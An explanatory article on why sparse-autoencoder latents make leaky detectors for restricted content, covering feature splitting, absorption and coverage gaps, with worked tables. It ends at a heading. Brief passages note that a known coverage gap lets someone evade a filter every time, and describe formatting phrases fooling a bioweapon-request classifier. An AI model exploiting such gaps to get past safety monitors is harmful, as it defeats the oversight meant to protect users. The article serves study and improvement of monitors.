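# Feature splitting and coverage gaps in concept detectors built from sparse autoencoders

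## How a sparse autoencoder becomes a concept detector

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, from a few active units out of thousands or millions. Many of those units respond to something a person can name, such as a landmark, a security hole in a piece of code, or insults. Developers can therefore detect restricted content (material they want or are legally required to flag or withhold, such as personal data or weapons information) by monitoring the relevant units while the model processes text. However, a unit that seems to represent a whole concept often covers only part of it, so a detector that relies on a few such units repeatedly misses the same kind of case. This happens because of what an SAE takes as input and what it is trained to do.

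### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, a few thousand in a mid-sized model. Most of the SAEs discussed below work on the residual stream, the running total that carries information from earlier layers to later ones. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) explains that the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, and that the model computes it the same way whether it is reading a prompt or writing a reply. A detector that reads activations can therefore run while the model is still writing its reply. Developers already use simple classifiers of this kind to screen for deception and for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to break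 its rules.

A list of 2,000 numbers is also a point in a space of 2,000 dimensions. Much of the field relies on the guess that a network represents concepts as directions in that space. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study by the AI company Anthropic, calls this the linear representation hypothesis. If it is right, an activation is roughly a sum of arrows, one for "written in French", another for "mentions a dog", and so on. The stronger a concept is at that token, the longer its arrow.

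A single neuron, meaning one number in the list of activations, is usually a poor detector for a concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Part of the explanation may be that a concept's direction doesn't have to line up with one neuron's axis. The other part is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly.

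*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses a toy case to show how three concepts can share two dimensions. Each concept is an arrow in a plane, 120 degrees from the other two. If only the first concept is present, a reading along its arrow gives 1 and a reading along each of the others gives −½. Setting negative readings to zero then gives exactly the right answer. But if all three concepts are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel, and the result looks the same as if none were there. Overlap causes little error only while few concepts are active at once. An SAE is trained to recover the arrows on the assumption that this is normally the case.

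### The autoencoder

An SAE handles one activation, *a*, at a time. Its encoder turns *a* into a much longer list *f*, and its decoder turns *f* back into an approximation of *a*:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc})$$

$$a' = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Each entry of *f* belongs to one unit, or latent. The encoder computes it by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in *a*, using that latent's row of weights in W_enc, and adding a constant from b_enc. ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero. A latent fires on a token when its entry is above zero. The decoder produces *a′* by adding up the directions of the latents that fired (their columns of W_dec), each scaled by its latent's entry in *f*, plus a fixed offset. The dictionary is the full set of latents with their directions. The SAE residual is *a* − *a′*, the part of *a* that the decoder fails to reproduce.

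Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss with two terms, averaged over a very large number of tokens:

$$L = \lVert a - a' \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 sparsity penalty on the latents' total activation, and λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents. Without some sparsity constraint, the problem has no useful solution, because a dictionary with more latents than *a* has dimensions can reconstruct *a* in infinitely many ways. The loss uses no labels, and no term rewards a latent for firing on every instance of a concept. When a latent does track something a person recognises, that is a by-product of training the SAE to reconstruct activations with few latents.

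The L1 penalty also shrinks the activations of latents that should fire, so newer designs impose sparsity in other ways. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studies TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which give each latent its own learned threshold, set any value below it to zero, and leave any value above it unchanged.

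A dictionary's width is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. Bricken and colleagues started from a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 latents wide. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. At each width, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could remain in the residual. The dictionaries released with *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) for a family of open models are more typical of what an outside developer can download. They have roughly 32,000 to 128,000 latents, with 50 or 100 active per token. In the narrowest dictionaries, 50 active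 latents is about one in 650.

Here a feature is a concept that the model itself represents, while a latent is a unit of the SAE that may or may not track one. Many papers call both things features, which makes it easy to assume that the model has a concept of X because the dictionary has a latent for X. The number of latents is also a poor guide to the number of features. In the 34-million-latent dictionary, about 65% of the latents never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, and Shi and colleagues add that many latents in large public dictionaries probably overlap.

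### Probes

The older way to find a concept in activations is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of raw activations, usually by logistic regression. It learns one weight for each number in *a* and flags the input when the weighted sum passes a threshold.

A latent in a plain ReLU dictionary has almost the same form as a probe, since it fires when its weighted sum plus its constant is above zero. But a probe learns its weights from examples of the concept, so training penalises it for each positive example it misses. The latent's weights come from the reconstruction loss above, which never penalises it for missing a case as long as other latents rebuild the activation.

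The k-sparse probe sits between the two. It is a linear classifier that may use only k selected latents, and someone has to choose which k. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, do it in three steps:

1. They train a logistic regression on all the latents at once, with an L1 penalty on its weights. This penalty falls on the classifier and is separate from the one that trained the SAE; it drives most of the weights to zero or close to it.
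2. They rank the latents by the size of their weights and keep the top k.
3. They train an ordinary linear probe on those k latents alone.

The experiments used the first letter of a word as the concept and values of k from 1 to 15. With k = 1, the method in effect finds the single latent that best represents the concept. With larger values, it can combine several latents.

### Counting hits and false alarms

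Recall is the share of true cases that a detector flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are true cases. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) and is high only when both are high. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags.

For rare content the false positive rate matters far more than its size suggests. Take an invented stream of 100,000 messages of which 100 contain restricted content, and three settings of a filter:

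| Recall | False positive rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8% | 0.15 |
| 40% | 0.01% | 40 | 60 | 10 | 80% | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90% | 0.90 |

Even with a false positive rate of 1%, eleven of every twelve flags are wrong, and reviewers will soon stop checking them. Raising the threshold removes the false alarms but lets most of the restricted messages through. Of the filters, only the third is very useful.

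Even there, a recall of 90% doesn't show which messages the filter misses. The ten missed messages might be scattered at random, or they might be every message that contains a phone number. In the second case the filter has a coverage gap, which is an identifiable part of the concept where recall is far below the filter's average. Someone who learns of the gap can use it to evade the filter every time.

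### From latents to a filter

A detector built on latents runs text through the model, records the activations of a few chosen latents at each token, pools them across tokens into one value for the whole text, and compares that value with a threshold.

The Qwen Team's filter for toxic text is about as simple as a concept detector can be. For English, they took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean examples and recorded whether each latent in a layer fired anywhere in each example. They ranked the latents by the share of toxic examples on which each fired minus the share of clean ones, and kept the top 1, 2, 5 or 10. The filter classifies new text as toxic if any chosen latent fires on any token, so it has no weights to fit after the selection. On 500 toxic and 500 clean examples held back for testing, the best layer gave an F1 above 0.90 in both models they tried, and using more than a very small number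 of latents helped little.

That is a good result for such a crude rule, but half of the test examples were toxic. An F1 of 0.90 could then mean catching 450 of 500 toxic texts and wrongly flagging 50 of 500 clean ones, a false positive rate of 10%. On the invented stream above, the same filter would raise about 10,000 false alarms to catch its 90 messages. Pooling makes this harder to fix. Suppose a latent fires by mistake on one token in 100,000, scattered evenly. Under an any-token rule, it will wrongly flag about one in a hundred harmless texts of 1,000 tokens. Adding latents to the list can only add flags, both correct and incorrect, so keeping the list short limits false alarms but leads to coverage gaps.

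Some other designs read only the last token. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a detector built for the Japanese technology group Rakuten. The detector skips pooling and passes latent activations to a trained classifier, which labels each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. The detector, which Rakuten put into service, was meant to strip personal data from users' messages before any further processing, so the team prioritized recall.

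### Why use latents at all

One advantage of these detectors is that a reviewer can see why a text was flagged. In *Qwen-Scope*, each positive result can be traced to a particular latent, layer and token, and the reviewer can look up what else makes that latent fire. Inspecting latents can also expose a flawed detector. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, preliminary work at Anthropic, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful requests about biological weapons. One latent with a large weight towards "harmless" fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics, because formatting requests happened to appear with harmless questions in the synthetic training data. When the team added each of three such phrases to 300 harmful prompts, the classifier labelled almost all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless. The same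 phrases also fooled a classifier trained on raw activations, whose weights had offered no comparable clue to the flaw.

The other attraction is that developers don't need labels to find candidate concepts. The dictionary is learned from unlabelled text, and a developer can search it for latents that look relevant before deciding what to monitor. Templeton and colleagues found latents this way that respond to security vulnerabilities, deception and dangerous content. Measuring how well a latent detects its concept does require labels, and the early evidence covered precision better than recall. For four latents with clear meanings, the team had another model grade about 1,000 firings each, and the strong firings fitted the latents' descriptions well, which bears on precision. The team had more difficulty measuring recall, which is how reliably a latent fires on text that matches its description.

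The dictionary itself can reduce a detector's recall in at least three ways. In feature splitting, a concept that one latent represents in a narrow dictionary is split among several more specific latents in a wider one, and a detector that uses only some of them misses the cases covered by the others. In feature absorption, a general latent does not activate on some cases it should cover because a more specific latent already includes the general direction there. With a missing concept, the model represents the concept but the dictionary has no dedicated latent for it, so the detector has no suitable latent to use.

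## How one latent splits into several as the dictionary grows

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023, after comparing dictionaries of different widths trained on the same small model. One of their examples is base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. The dictionary with 512 latents has a single base64 latent, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary with 4,096 latents has three, which together cover roughly what the single latent covered. One fires mainly on letters, another mainly on digits, and the third on base64 strings that decode to readable text. The dictionary with 16,384 latents has many more base64 latents.

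Latents for ordinary words split too. Another of the team's dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", in different contexts. But when the team traced the latents for technical writing from one width to the next, they found that some had split and others had merged, so widening a dictionary doesn't simply divide each latent into several.

Templeton and colleagues saw the same splitting in Claude 3 Sonnet. Their dictionary of 1 million latents has one for San Francisco, the 4 million dictionary has two, and the 34 million dictionary has eleven, all pointing in similar directions and each representing something more specific. The dictionary grew about 32-fold, but the number of working latents grew only about elevenfold because most latents in the largest dictionary never fired. San Francisco's share of the working latents may therefore have stayed constant. This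 is a single concept, chosen because it illustrates splitting well, so it doesn't establish a general rule.

### Counting the pieces

Judging by eye which latents belong to one concept doesn't scale, so Chanin and colleagues count splits with the k-sparse probe. They start with the latent that best detects the concept, then add others one at a time. If an added latent raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03, they treat the concept as split across it and the latents before it. *Tree SAE* (2026) reuses this procedure on first letters, but also requires an F1 above 0.4 before counting a latent as representing a letter.

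Take an invented sample of 1,000 words that begin with L. In 650 the L is lowercase, in 310 only the first letter is a capital, and 40 are written entirely in capitals. Suppose the dictionary has one latent for each group and none of them ever fires by mistake:

| Latents in the probe | Recall | F1 | Gain in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase | 65% | 0.79 | |
| Lowercase and capital | 96% | 0.98 | 0.19 |
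| Lowercase, capital and all capitals | 100% | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The rule counts only two latents because the last gain in F1 is under 0.03. That is a reasonable description of the dictionary, but a detector built on those two latents would have a coverage gap, missing every word in all capitals. F1 changes very little when a detector misses a small share of cases, and the gaps that someone might exploit can be very small.

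Other ways of counting a concept's latents give larger numbers. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) selected 77 latents that respond to the names of months in an SAE for the open model Mistral-7B. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the total activation of the 77. The count of 77 includes latents that would be redundant in a probe, but it gives some idea of how many latents a wide dictionary can use to represent twelve words.

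### Splitting or a new concept

A wider dictionary also has latents for concepts that the narrower one lacked. Near the San Francisco latents, Templeton and colleagues found a group for earthquakes in the dictionaries with 4 million and 34 million latents, but nothing similar nearby in the one with 1 million. If a latent has split, someone building a detector can find a broader version in the narrower dictionary, but if the concept is new, they will find no dedicated latent there.

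In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents in a wider dictionary carry information that a narrower one lacks by moving latents between dictionaries, which they call stitching. They trained eight dictionaries, with widths from 768 to 98,304, on one layer of OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, and also used two public dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B. They add one latent from a wider dictionary to a narrower one and measure the reconstruction error again. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the narrower dictionary was missing, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the narrower dictionary already had that information and now adds it twice, and they call the latent a reconstruction latent.

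Testing every combination would take too much computing, so they sorted latents by direction. For each latent in the wider dictionary, they found the closest one in the narrower dictionary by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two latents point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. On GPT-2, latents whose best match was below 0.7 mostly reduced the error when added, so they used 0.7 as the cutoff. On Gemma they used 0.4. Because the cutoffs differ so much, the sorting is probably best treated as a rule of thumb.

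In a comparison of dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the wider dictionary's latents (43%) had no close match in the narrower one. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches have a similarity of only about 0.3. When that latent is active, the narrower dictionary's squared error is 0.59 higher than at other times. The wider dictionary's error also rises, but by half as much. At least at this small scale, then, much of the extra width represents information that the narrower dictionary did not reconstruct.

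The remaining latents in the wider dictionary mostly re-encode information the narrow one already captured. To convert a narrow dictionary into a wider one, the team added the novel latents and then swapped each group of old latents for its counterparts. Adding novel latents raised the average number of latents active per token, while swapping lowered it on average and still reduced the reconstruction error. The finer latents therefore describe the same activations with fewer latents active, which SAE training rewards.

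The same reward for sparsity can also combine concepts into one latent. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need six latents, with two active for a blue square. A dictionary with room for nine can have one latent for each combination, so that only one is active at a time. This is sparser and adds no information, but the dictionary no longer has a latent for blue. Detecting blue now takes three latents, and a detector that uses only "blue square" and "blue circle" will miss blue triangles.

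The team trained a second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", on the first one's latents to see how common such combinations are. It approximates each of the 49,152 latent directions in a GPT-2 dictionary using about four directions from a smaller dictionary of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into pieces for science, famous people, astronomy and German, along with less fitting ones for electricity and words starting with a capital E. The pieces accounted for 55% of the variance in the latent directions. The team also gave a language model descriptions of a latent's pieces and asked it to pick out that latent from five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

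The pieces also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of 3,072, which is good evidence that many narrow latents are partly mixtures of broader ones. But the pieces left 45% of the variance unexplained. Some of that may be detail that only the wider dictionary has, and some may be variance that four pieces are too few to explain.

### Finer concepts or a side effect of training

Bricken and colleagues suspected that the finer latents reflect real structure in the model. They conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would recover an ideal set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters with similar directions. A dictionary with too few latents would represent a whole cluster with one latent, and a wider one would separate its members. On this view, a narrow dictionary summarizes a wide one, so choosing exactly the right width matters less than it would seem.

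There is some evidence that the splits between latents are not arbitrary, because they line up with differences in what the model predicts. A broad latent for "the" in mathematical text raises the probability of general terms such as "denominator" and "remainder", while a narrower latent for "the" in machine learning text raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". The split of base64 into letters and digits also matches a difference in prediction. The model's tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a token made of digits can't be followed by another digit, and the latent for digits makes digits less likely to come next.

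Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found a case of splitting that looks much worse. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "Anna met Tom for lunch, and Tom passed the menu to", where the right answer is Anna. The model tracks whether the correct name came first or second. This has only two possible values, but at one point in the model their dictionaries of 1,024 latents split it among ten or more latents. Each fired on a small group of sentences, mostly without overlap, and the team could find no clear meaning in the groups. The same dictionaries mostly failed to learn latents for another piece of information the model used there, even though they had latents to spare.

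Makelov and colleagues then built artificial data from two round clouds of points, for which an ideal dictionary would seem to need two latents, one for each cloud. But a dictionary with enough randomly chosen latents gets a lower training loss than that. They show that such a dictionary exists for any strength of the L1 penalty, even with unlimited data, so more training text wouldn't help.

The likely reason is that each point sits some way from the centre of its cloud. Two latents can reproduce the centres but little of the scatter around them, while a large random set includes some latents that happen to point towards almost any given point. The training loss includes all reconstruction error, even error on meaningless scatter. How far this carries over to a language model depends on whether the scatter in real activations is also meaningless. The scatter in the toy data is noise by construction,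 but a language model might use the difference between two sentences about San Francisco. Makelov and colleagues say that splitting a two-valued concept doesn't necessarily mean the SAE has failed, since that concept may not belong in the sparsest description of the model's state.

Even without noise, an SAE can fail to keep one latent per concept when a specific concept appears only alongside a more general one. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions a dictionary must meet once training can no longer improve it by small changes. Roughly, a dictionary can stably represent a set of features when switching one off leaves the others free to take the same range of values as before. Two unrelated concepts meet this condition, but San Francisco and the Golden Gate Bridge don't, because text unrelated to San Francisco won't be about the bridge either. The SAE can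 then lower its loss by moving away from one latent per concept, even if the model's own representation has no flaw. The same analysis accounts for absorption.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts don't fit the definition of a feature used so far, which follows the linear representation hypothesis in treating each feature as a single direction. When researchers plot a model's activations for the seven days of the week, the points form a ring, with Monday next to Tuesday and Sunday next to Monday. No single latent can describe this ring, because a ring needs two dimensions and a latent can only fire more or less strongly along one direction.

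Dalili and Mahdavi prove how many latents such a feature requires when an SAE can use only a few at once. Let *d* be the number of dimensions that the feature occupies, *k* the number of latents that may fire for it, *t* the length of its part of the activation, and *ε* the largest error allowed. If *k* is smaller than *d*, then for small enough errors the number of latents *N* must satisfy

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

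where *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on the error. If *k* is at least *d*, then *d* latents are enough and the error can be zero.

A ring, for which *d* is 2, is easy to check by hand. Suppose only one latent may fire, and the error must stay within 10% of the ring's radius. Each latent then covers the points within about 6 degrees of its line, so covering the whole ring takes 16 latents. Halving the permitted error raises that to 32. (The theorem lets a latent's activation be negative, so one line covers opposite sides of the ring. Ordinary latents can't have negative activations, which doubles both numbers.) The minimum grows faster in higher dimensions. For a three-dimensional feature with one active latent, halving the permitted error multiplies the minimum by four.

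The proof assumes that the feature takes every value within some continuous patch of its space. If each weekday were a single point, the assumption would fail, and seven latents could reproduce the feature perfectly. Real activations for "Monday" vary with the sentence, so the assumption may still be roughly true, but that has to be checked for each concept.

The condition that *k* is smaller than *d* is the bigger worry. Public dictionaries often have 50 or 100 latents active per token, and a ring needs only two dimensions, so an SAE could use two or three latents for the ring without having to split it. Other concepts in the same sentence also take up active latents, and the theorem alone doesn't determine how many are left for the ring.

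Dalili and Mahdavi also give a reason for splitting that doesn't depend on a shortage of active latents. Two latents at right angles can together reproduce every point in a plane. For a point at distance 1 from the origin, halfway between their directions, each needs an activation of 0.71, for a total of 1.41. A single latent pointing at it would need an activation of only 1. Since the L1 penalty grows with total activation, adding this diagonal latent lowers the loss, even though the first two could already reproduce the point. The same argument works for any other direction in the plane. Spare latents in a wide dictionary can therefore always lower the loss by dividing an existing concept more finely.

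This proof covers the L1 penalty and assumes that data is spread evenly over the feature's space and that each input gets the best possible activations. Dalili and Mahdavi say it doesn't show that TopK training must end in a split dictionary. They also tested TopK on artificial activations whose features they knew. When they cut the number of active latents from 64 to 32, the number of latents sharing most of a 16-dimensional feature rose from about 32 to about 647, while the number for a four-dimensional feature stayed at around 8. This fits the theorem well, since the features with the most dimensions should run short of active latents first.

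Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for concepts like this in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They wrote sentence templates, filled in values such as ages, temperatures, colours and years, and plotted the resulting activations. The points lay along smooth curves and surfaces, with similar values next to each other. The model also seems to use these shapes, because its answers changed gradually when the team pushed its activations gradually from one value towards the next.

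They then trained SAEs of five designs on the same layer and kept only those that accounted for at least 85% of the variance in the activations. On average, none of the designs represented a curved concept with a small group of latents that all fire together at strengths that vary along the curve, though an SAE could in principle do this. Reconstructing a curve took far more latents than the curve has dimensions, and each latent covered a limited stretch. For years, most SAEs had some latents for the decade and others for the last digit, which fired on every tenth year. For days of the week, different latents represented different days.

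A detector built on such latents has gaps. For example, if the designer of a date-of-birth filter picked latents using examples from the 1970s and 1980s, the filter could do very well on test data from those decades but miss most birth dates from the 1990s.

Bhalla and colleagues also give a reason to doubt some of the sorting by direction described above. Latents that cover different stretches of one curve needn't point in similar directions. For colours, days and temperatures, cosine similarity failed to group the latents that belonged together, while statistics on which latents fire together did much better. So when stitching labels a latent novel because no latent in the narrower dictionary points in a similar direction, that latent may sometimes be a new piece of an old concept. The comparison used only three latents for each of three concepts, too few to show how often this happens.

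### What would settle it

If the finer latents are real, they should reappear in other dictionaries. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that models have a fixed set of basic features, and they base their argument mainly on this reappearance. They prove that if each activation is a sum of a few such features, wider dictionaries should recover more of them, starting with the most common. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, using dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 latents wide. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a close match in every wider one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions.

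That is much more stability than one would expect if wider dictionaries only cut everything into smaller pieces. But recurrence is limited evidence that a latent is meaningful. When Makelov and colleagues retrained their dictionaries with different random starting points and different data, the apparently meaningless latents for name order also recurred more often than chance would predict. If the training loss favours certain splits, they will recur whether or not they are meaningful. Peng and colleagues' theory assumes that the dictionary allows the right number of active latents, and they have yet to test it on the residual streams that most detectors use.

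A cleaner test uses a network where the number of features has a known limit. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) did this with small networks trained on three simple logic tasks. With an adequate L1 penalty, the number of features the SAE found levelled off as the dictionary grew, but with a very weak penalty it kept growing up to the largest width tried, 16 times the size of the layer. The extra latents could only be fragments of features, because there were no more features to find.

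Too few active latents can also cause splitting, as Dalili and Mahdavi's experiment with artificial activations showed. Similarly, Peng and colleagues found that in real embeddings a latent for a broad concept lost much of its coverage at medium widths, but not when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents as the largest. In Bhalla and colleagues' artificial data, an intermediate setting worked best, with fragmented concepts on one side and redundant latents on the other. All these experiments kept the activations the same and changed only the SAE's settings, so any splitting that appeared under some settings and disappeared under others can't be a fact about the model.

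The most direct test of a particular split would be to intervene on it. A researcher could take a sentence where one of the San Francisco latents is active, turn that latent down and a sibling up by the same amount, and see whether the model's output changes as the two descriptions predict. If it does, the model distinguishes the two cases, whatever led the SAE to separate them. If swapping in ten siblings, one at a time, doesn't change the output, the split probably reflects the SAE's training loss.

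My reading of this evidence would be too neat if it picked one side for every concept.

The differences between years, or between uses of "the", are often real, and the model uses them. But the boundaries between latents depend heavily on the autoencoder's width, sparsity and loss.

### What happens to a detector at the next width

A detector suffers either way, because both kinds of split leave each latent with a smaller part of the concept. Peng and colleagues measured this for a very simple concept, text that starts with the letter "a". At three widths they took the latent that represents "a" in general and checked how often it fired for different second letters:

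| Width | Recall on "ah" | Recall on "ab" | Recall on "ap" | Recall on "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

With 512 latents in the dictionary, the general latent detects the whole concept fairly well. With 2,048, it misses about three quarters of the "ab" cases, most of which a separate "ab" latent now detects. By 131,072, the general latent has recovered, and the specific ones exist alongside it. The recovery isn't due to width alone, since the widest dictionary also allowed 128 active latents, while the two narrower ones allowed only 32.

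The usual checks would not have caught the drop. The team broke down each latent's direction into directions from the widest dictionary, and the general "a" direction made up most of it at both 512 and 2,048 latents. Someone who moved a detector from one dictionary to the other by matching the closest direction could easily pick this latent and assume it still did the same job. Reconstruction error would not have revealed the problem either. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, it fell with every increase in width, from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.14 at 98,304, so a developer who chose by reconstruction error would always take the widest dictionary.

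For San Francisco, the same developer would go from watching the city's only latent to watching one of eleven. If the eleven divided the text about the city evenly, recall would fall to about 9%, though every flag the detector raised could still be correct.

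## Why a general latent falls silent on some of its own cases

In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, the general latent for "a" did not fire on most "ab" text but still looked like a latent for the whole letter. Ordinary splitting is easier to spot because each latent covers a recognisable part of the concept, such as lowercase or capital L, and a developer who finds one will probably look for the other. Chanin and colleagues named the less visible pattern feature absorption, because the more specific latent has absorbed the general direction.

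### A latent for S that misses "short"

One example comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. A dictionary of about 16,000 latents for an early layer of Gemma 2 2B has a latent that appears to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe on the same activations recognises its first letter. Instead, a different latent fires, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

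The direction of the "short" latent contains a little of the S direction. Its cosine similarity with the probe is 0.12, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so on "short" it adds roughly as much of the S direction as the S latent normally would.

To find out whether the model uses that contribution, the team ran an ablation, which means switching off one component and measuring what changes. They gave the model a few words with their first letters, followed by "short", and had it supply the letter. They then compared its score for S with its average score for the other 25 letters. Setting the "short" latent to zero cut this lead by more than 6 points, while no other latent had an effect of even half a point. (They added the SAE residual back in, so that reconstruction error wouldn't affect the answer.)

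Switching off the latent also removes everything else it encodes about the word "short", and that loss might have caused the drop. The team therefore repeated the ablation after removing the probe's S direction from the latent, and the effect almost disappeared. For this word, at least, there is strong evidence that the model gets the first letter from the "short" latent's component along the S direction.

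### Why training favours the gap

Absorption lowers the training loss, as a case with two features shows. Let *g* be the direction of a general feature, such as "starts with S", and *s* the direction of a specific one, such as "short". The directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the specific feature never appears without the general one. A token's activation is then *g*, *g* + *s*, or zero if neither feature is present.

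Chanin and colleagues consider two latents whose weights depend on a number *d* between 0 and 1:

| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| General | *g* − *d s* | *g* |
| Specific | *s* | *s* + *d g* |

When *d* = 0, each latent represents exactly one feature. As *d* rises, the general latent's encoder subtracts more whenever the specific feature is present, and the specific latent's decoder adds back the missing amount.

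The encoder multiplies its row by the activation, and this product is 1 for a direction with itself and 0 for two directions at right angles. On a token with only the general feature, the general latent has an activation of 1 and the specific latent 0, so the decoder returns *g*. On a token with both features, the activations and the reconstruction are

$$f_1 = (g - d\,s)\cdot(g + s) = 1 - d$$

$$f_2 = s\cdot(g + s) = 1$$

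$$a' = (1 - d)\,g + (s + d\,g) = g + s$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every value of *d*, so only the sparsity penalty can favour one value over another. Let *p*₁₀ be the share of tokens with the general feature alone and *p*₁₁ the share with both. The total activation is 1 on the first group and 2 − *d* on the second, which gives an expected penalty (before multiplying by λ) of

$$p_{11}(2 - d) + p_{10}$$

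The penalty falls steadily as *d* rises and is lowest at *d* = 1. Suppose 20% of tokens have only the general feature and 5% have both:

| *d* | General latent's activation when both are present | Expected penalty | Recall, threshold 0 | Recall, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 100% | 80% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 80% | 80% |

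At *d* = 1 the general latent misses a fifth of its cases, which are exactly the tokens with the specific feature. A detector built on this latent has zero recall on those tokens, even though the dictionary's reconstruction error is zero. A single word such as "short" accounts for only a small share of all S words, but any word common enough to have its own latent can create such a coverage gap, and each gap further lowers the detector's overall recall.

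The proof compares solutions within one family, so it doesn't show that training must end at full absorption, or that no other arrangement does better. It also assumes features at right angles that always appear at the same strength. The proof also lets the specific latent's decoder column get longer as *d* rises, which lowers the penalty because a longer column needs less activation to produce the same output. Many SAEs rule this out by fixing every column at length 1. With that restriction, the penalty still falls as *d* rises, but only to about 0.27, so the incentive is weaker.

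According to *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, the incentive arises whenever one concept implies another. Restricted content contains many such pairs. For example, a phone number is personal data, and a question about a particular nerve agent is a question about chemical weapons.

### Artificial data and partial absorption

Chanin and colleagues tested the argument by training a small SAE on artificial activations containing four features at right angles, one present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the features appeared independently, the SAE learned one accurate latent for each. The team then made one of the rarer features appear only together with the common one, changing nothing else. This gives the same probabilities as the table above, and the SAE learned the solution with *d* = 1. The general latent fired only when the specific feature was absent,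 and the specific latent's direction became the sum of the two features' directions. The other two latents were unaffected.

The SAE had a latent available for every feature, and each feature was a single direction. So the gap can't come from having too few latents or from a concept that needs several dimensions, both of which cause splitting.

Features in a real model vary in strength. When the team let the general feature's strength vary a little, the general latent often kept firing on the shared cases, but weakly. Its activation was 1.00 when the general feature appeared alone at full strength and 0.22 when the specific feature was also present. With both present, reducing the general feature's strength to 0.90 lowered the activation to 0.12, and reducing it to 0.75 lowered the activation to zero. The team calls this partial absorption. The specific latent contains the two directions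 in a fixed ratio, so it can't reproduce inputs where the ratio differs, and the general latent adds a small correction.

Partial absorption also appeared when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent then had an activation of 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1.00 when only the general feature was present.

Whether a detector misses these cases depends on its threshold. A threshold just above zero would catch an activation of 0.22, but a threshold of 0.5 would not. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms can therefore make the detector miss cases of partial absorption, where the latent still fires weakly.

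Replacing the L1 penalty with a limit on the number of active latents doesn't remove the incentive for absorption. Absorption again appeared clearly in a variant of the TopK SAE trained on twelve artificial features, with an average of two latents active per input. If one latent can reproduce two features, the limit leaves room for another latent to be active, which improves the reconstruction.

### Why the strongest examples look fine

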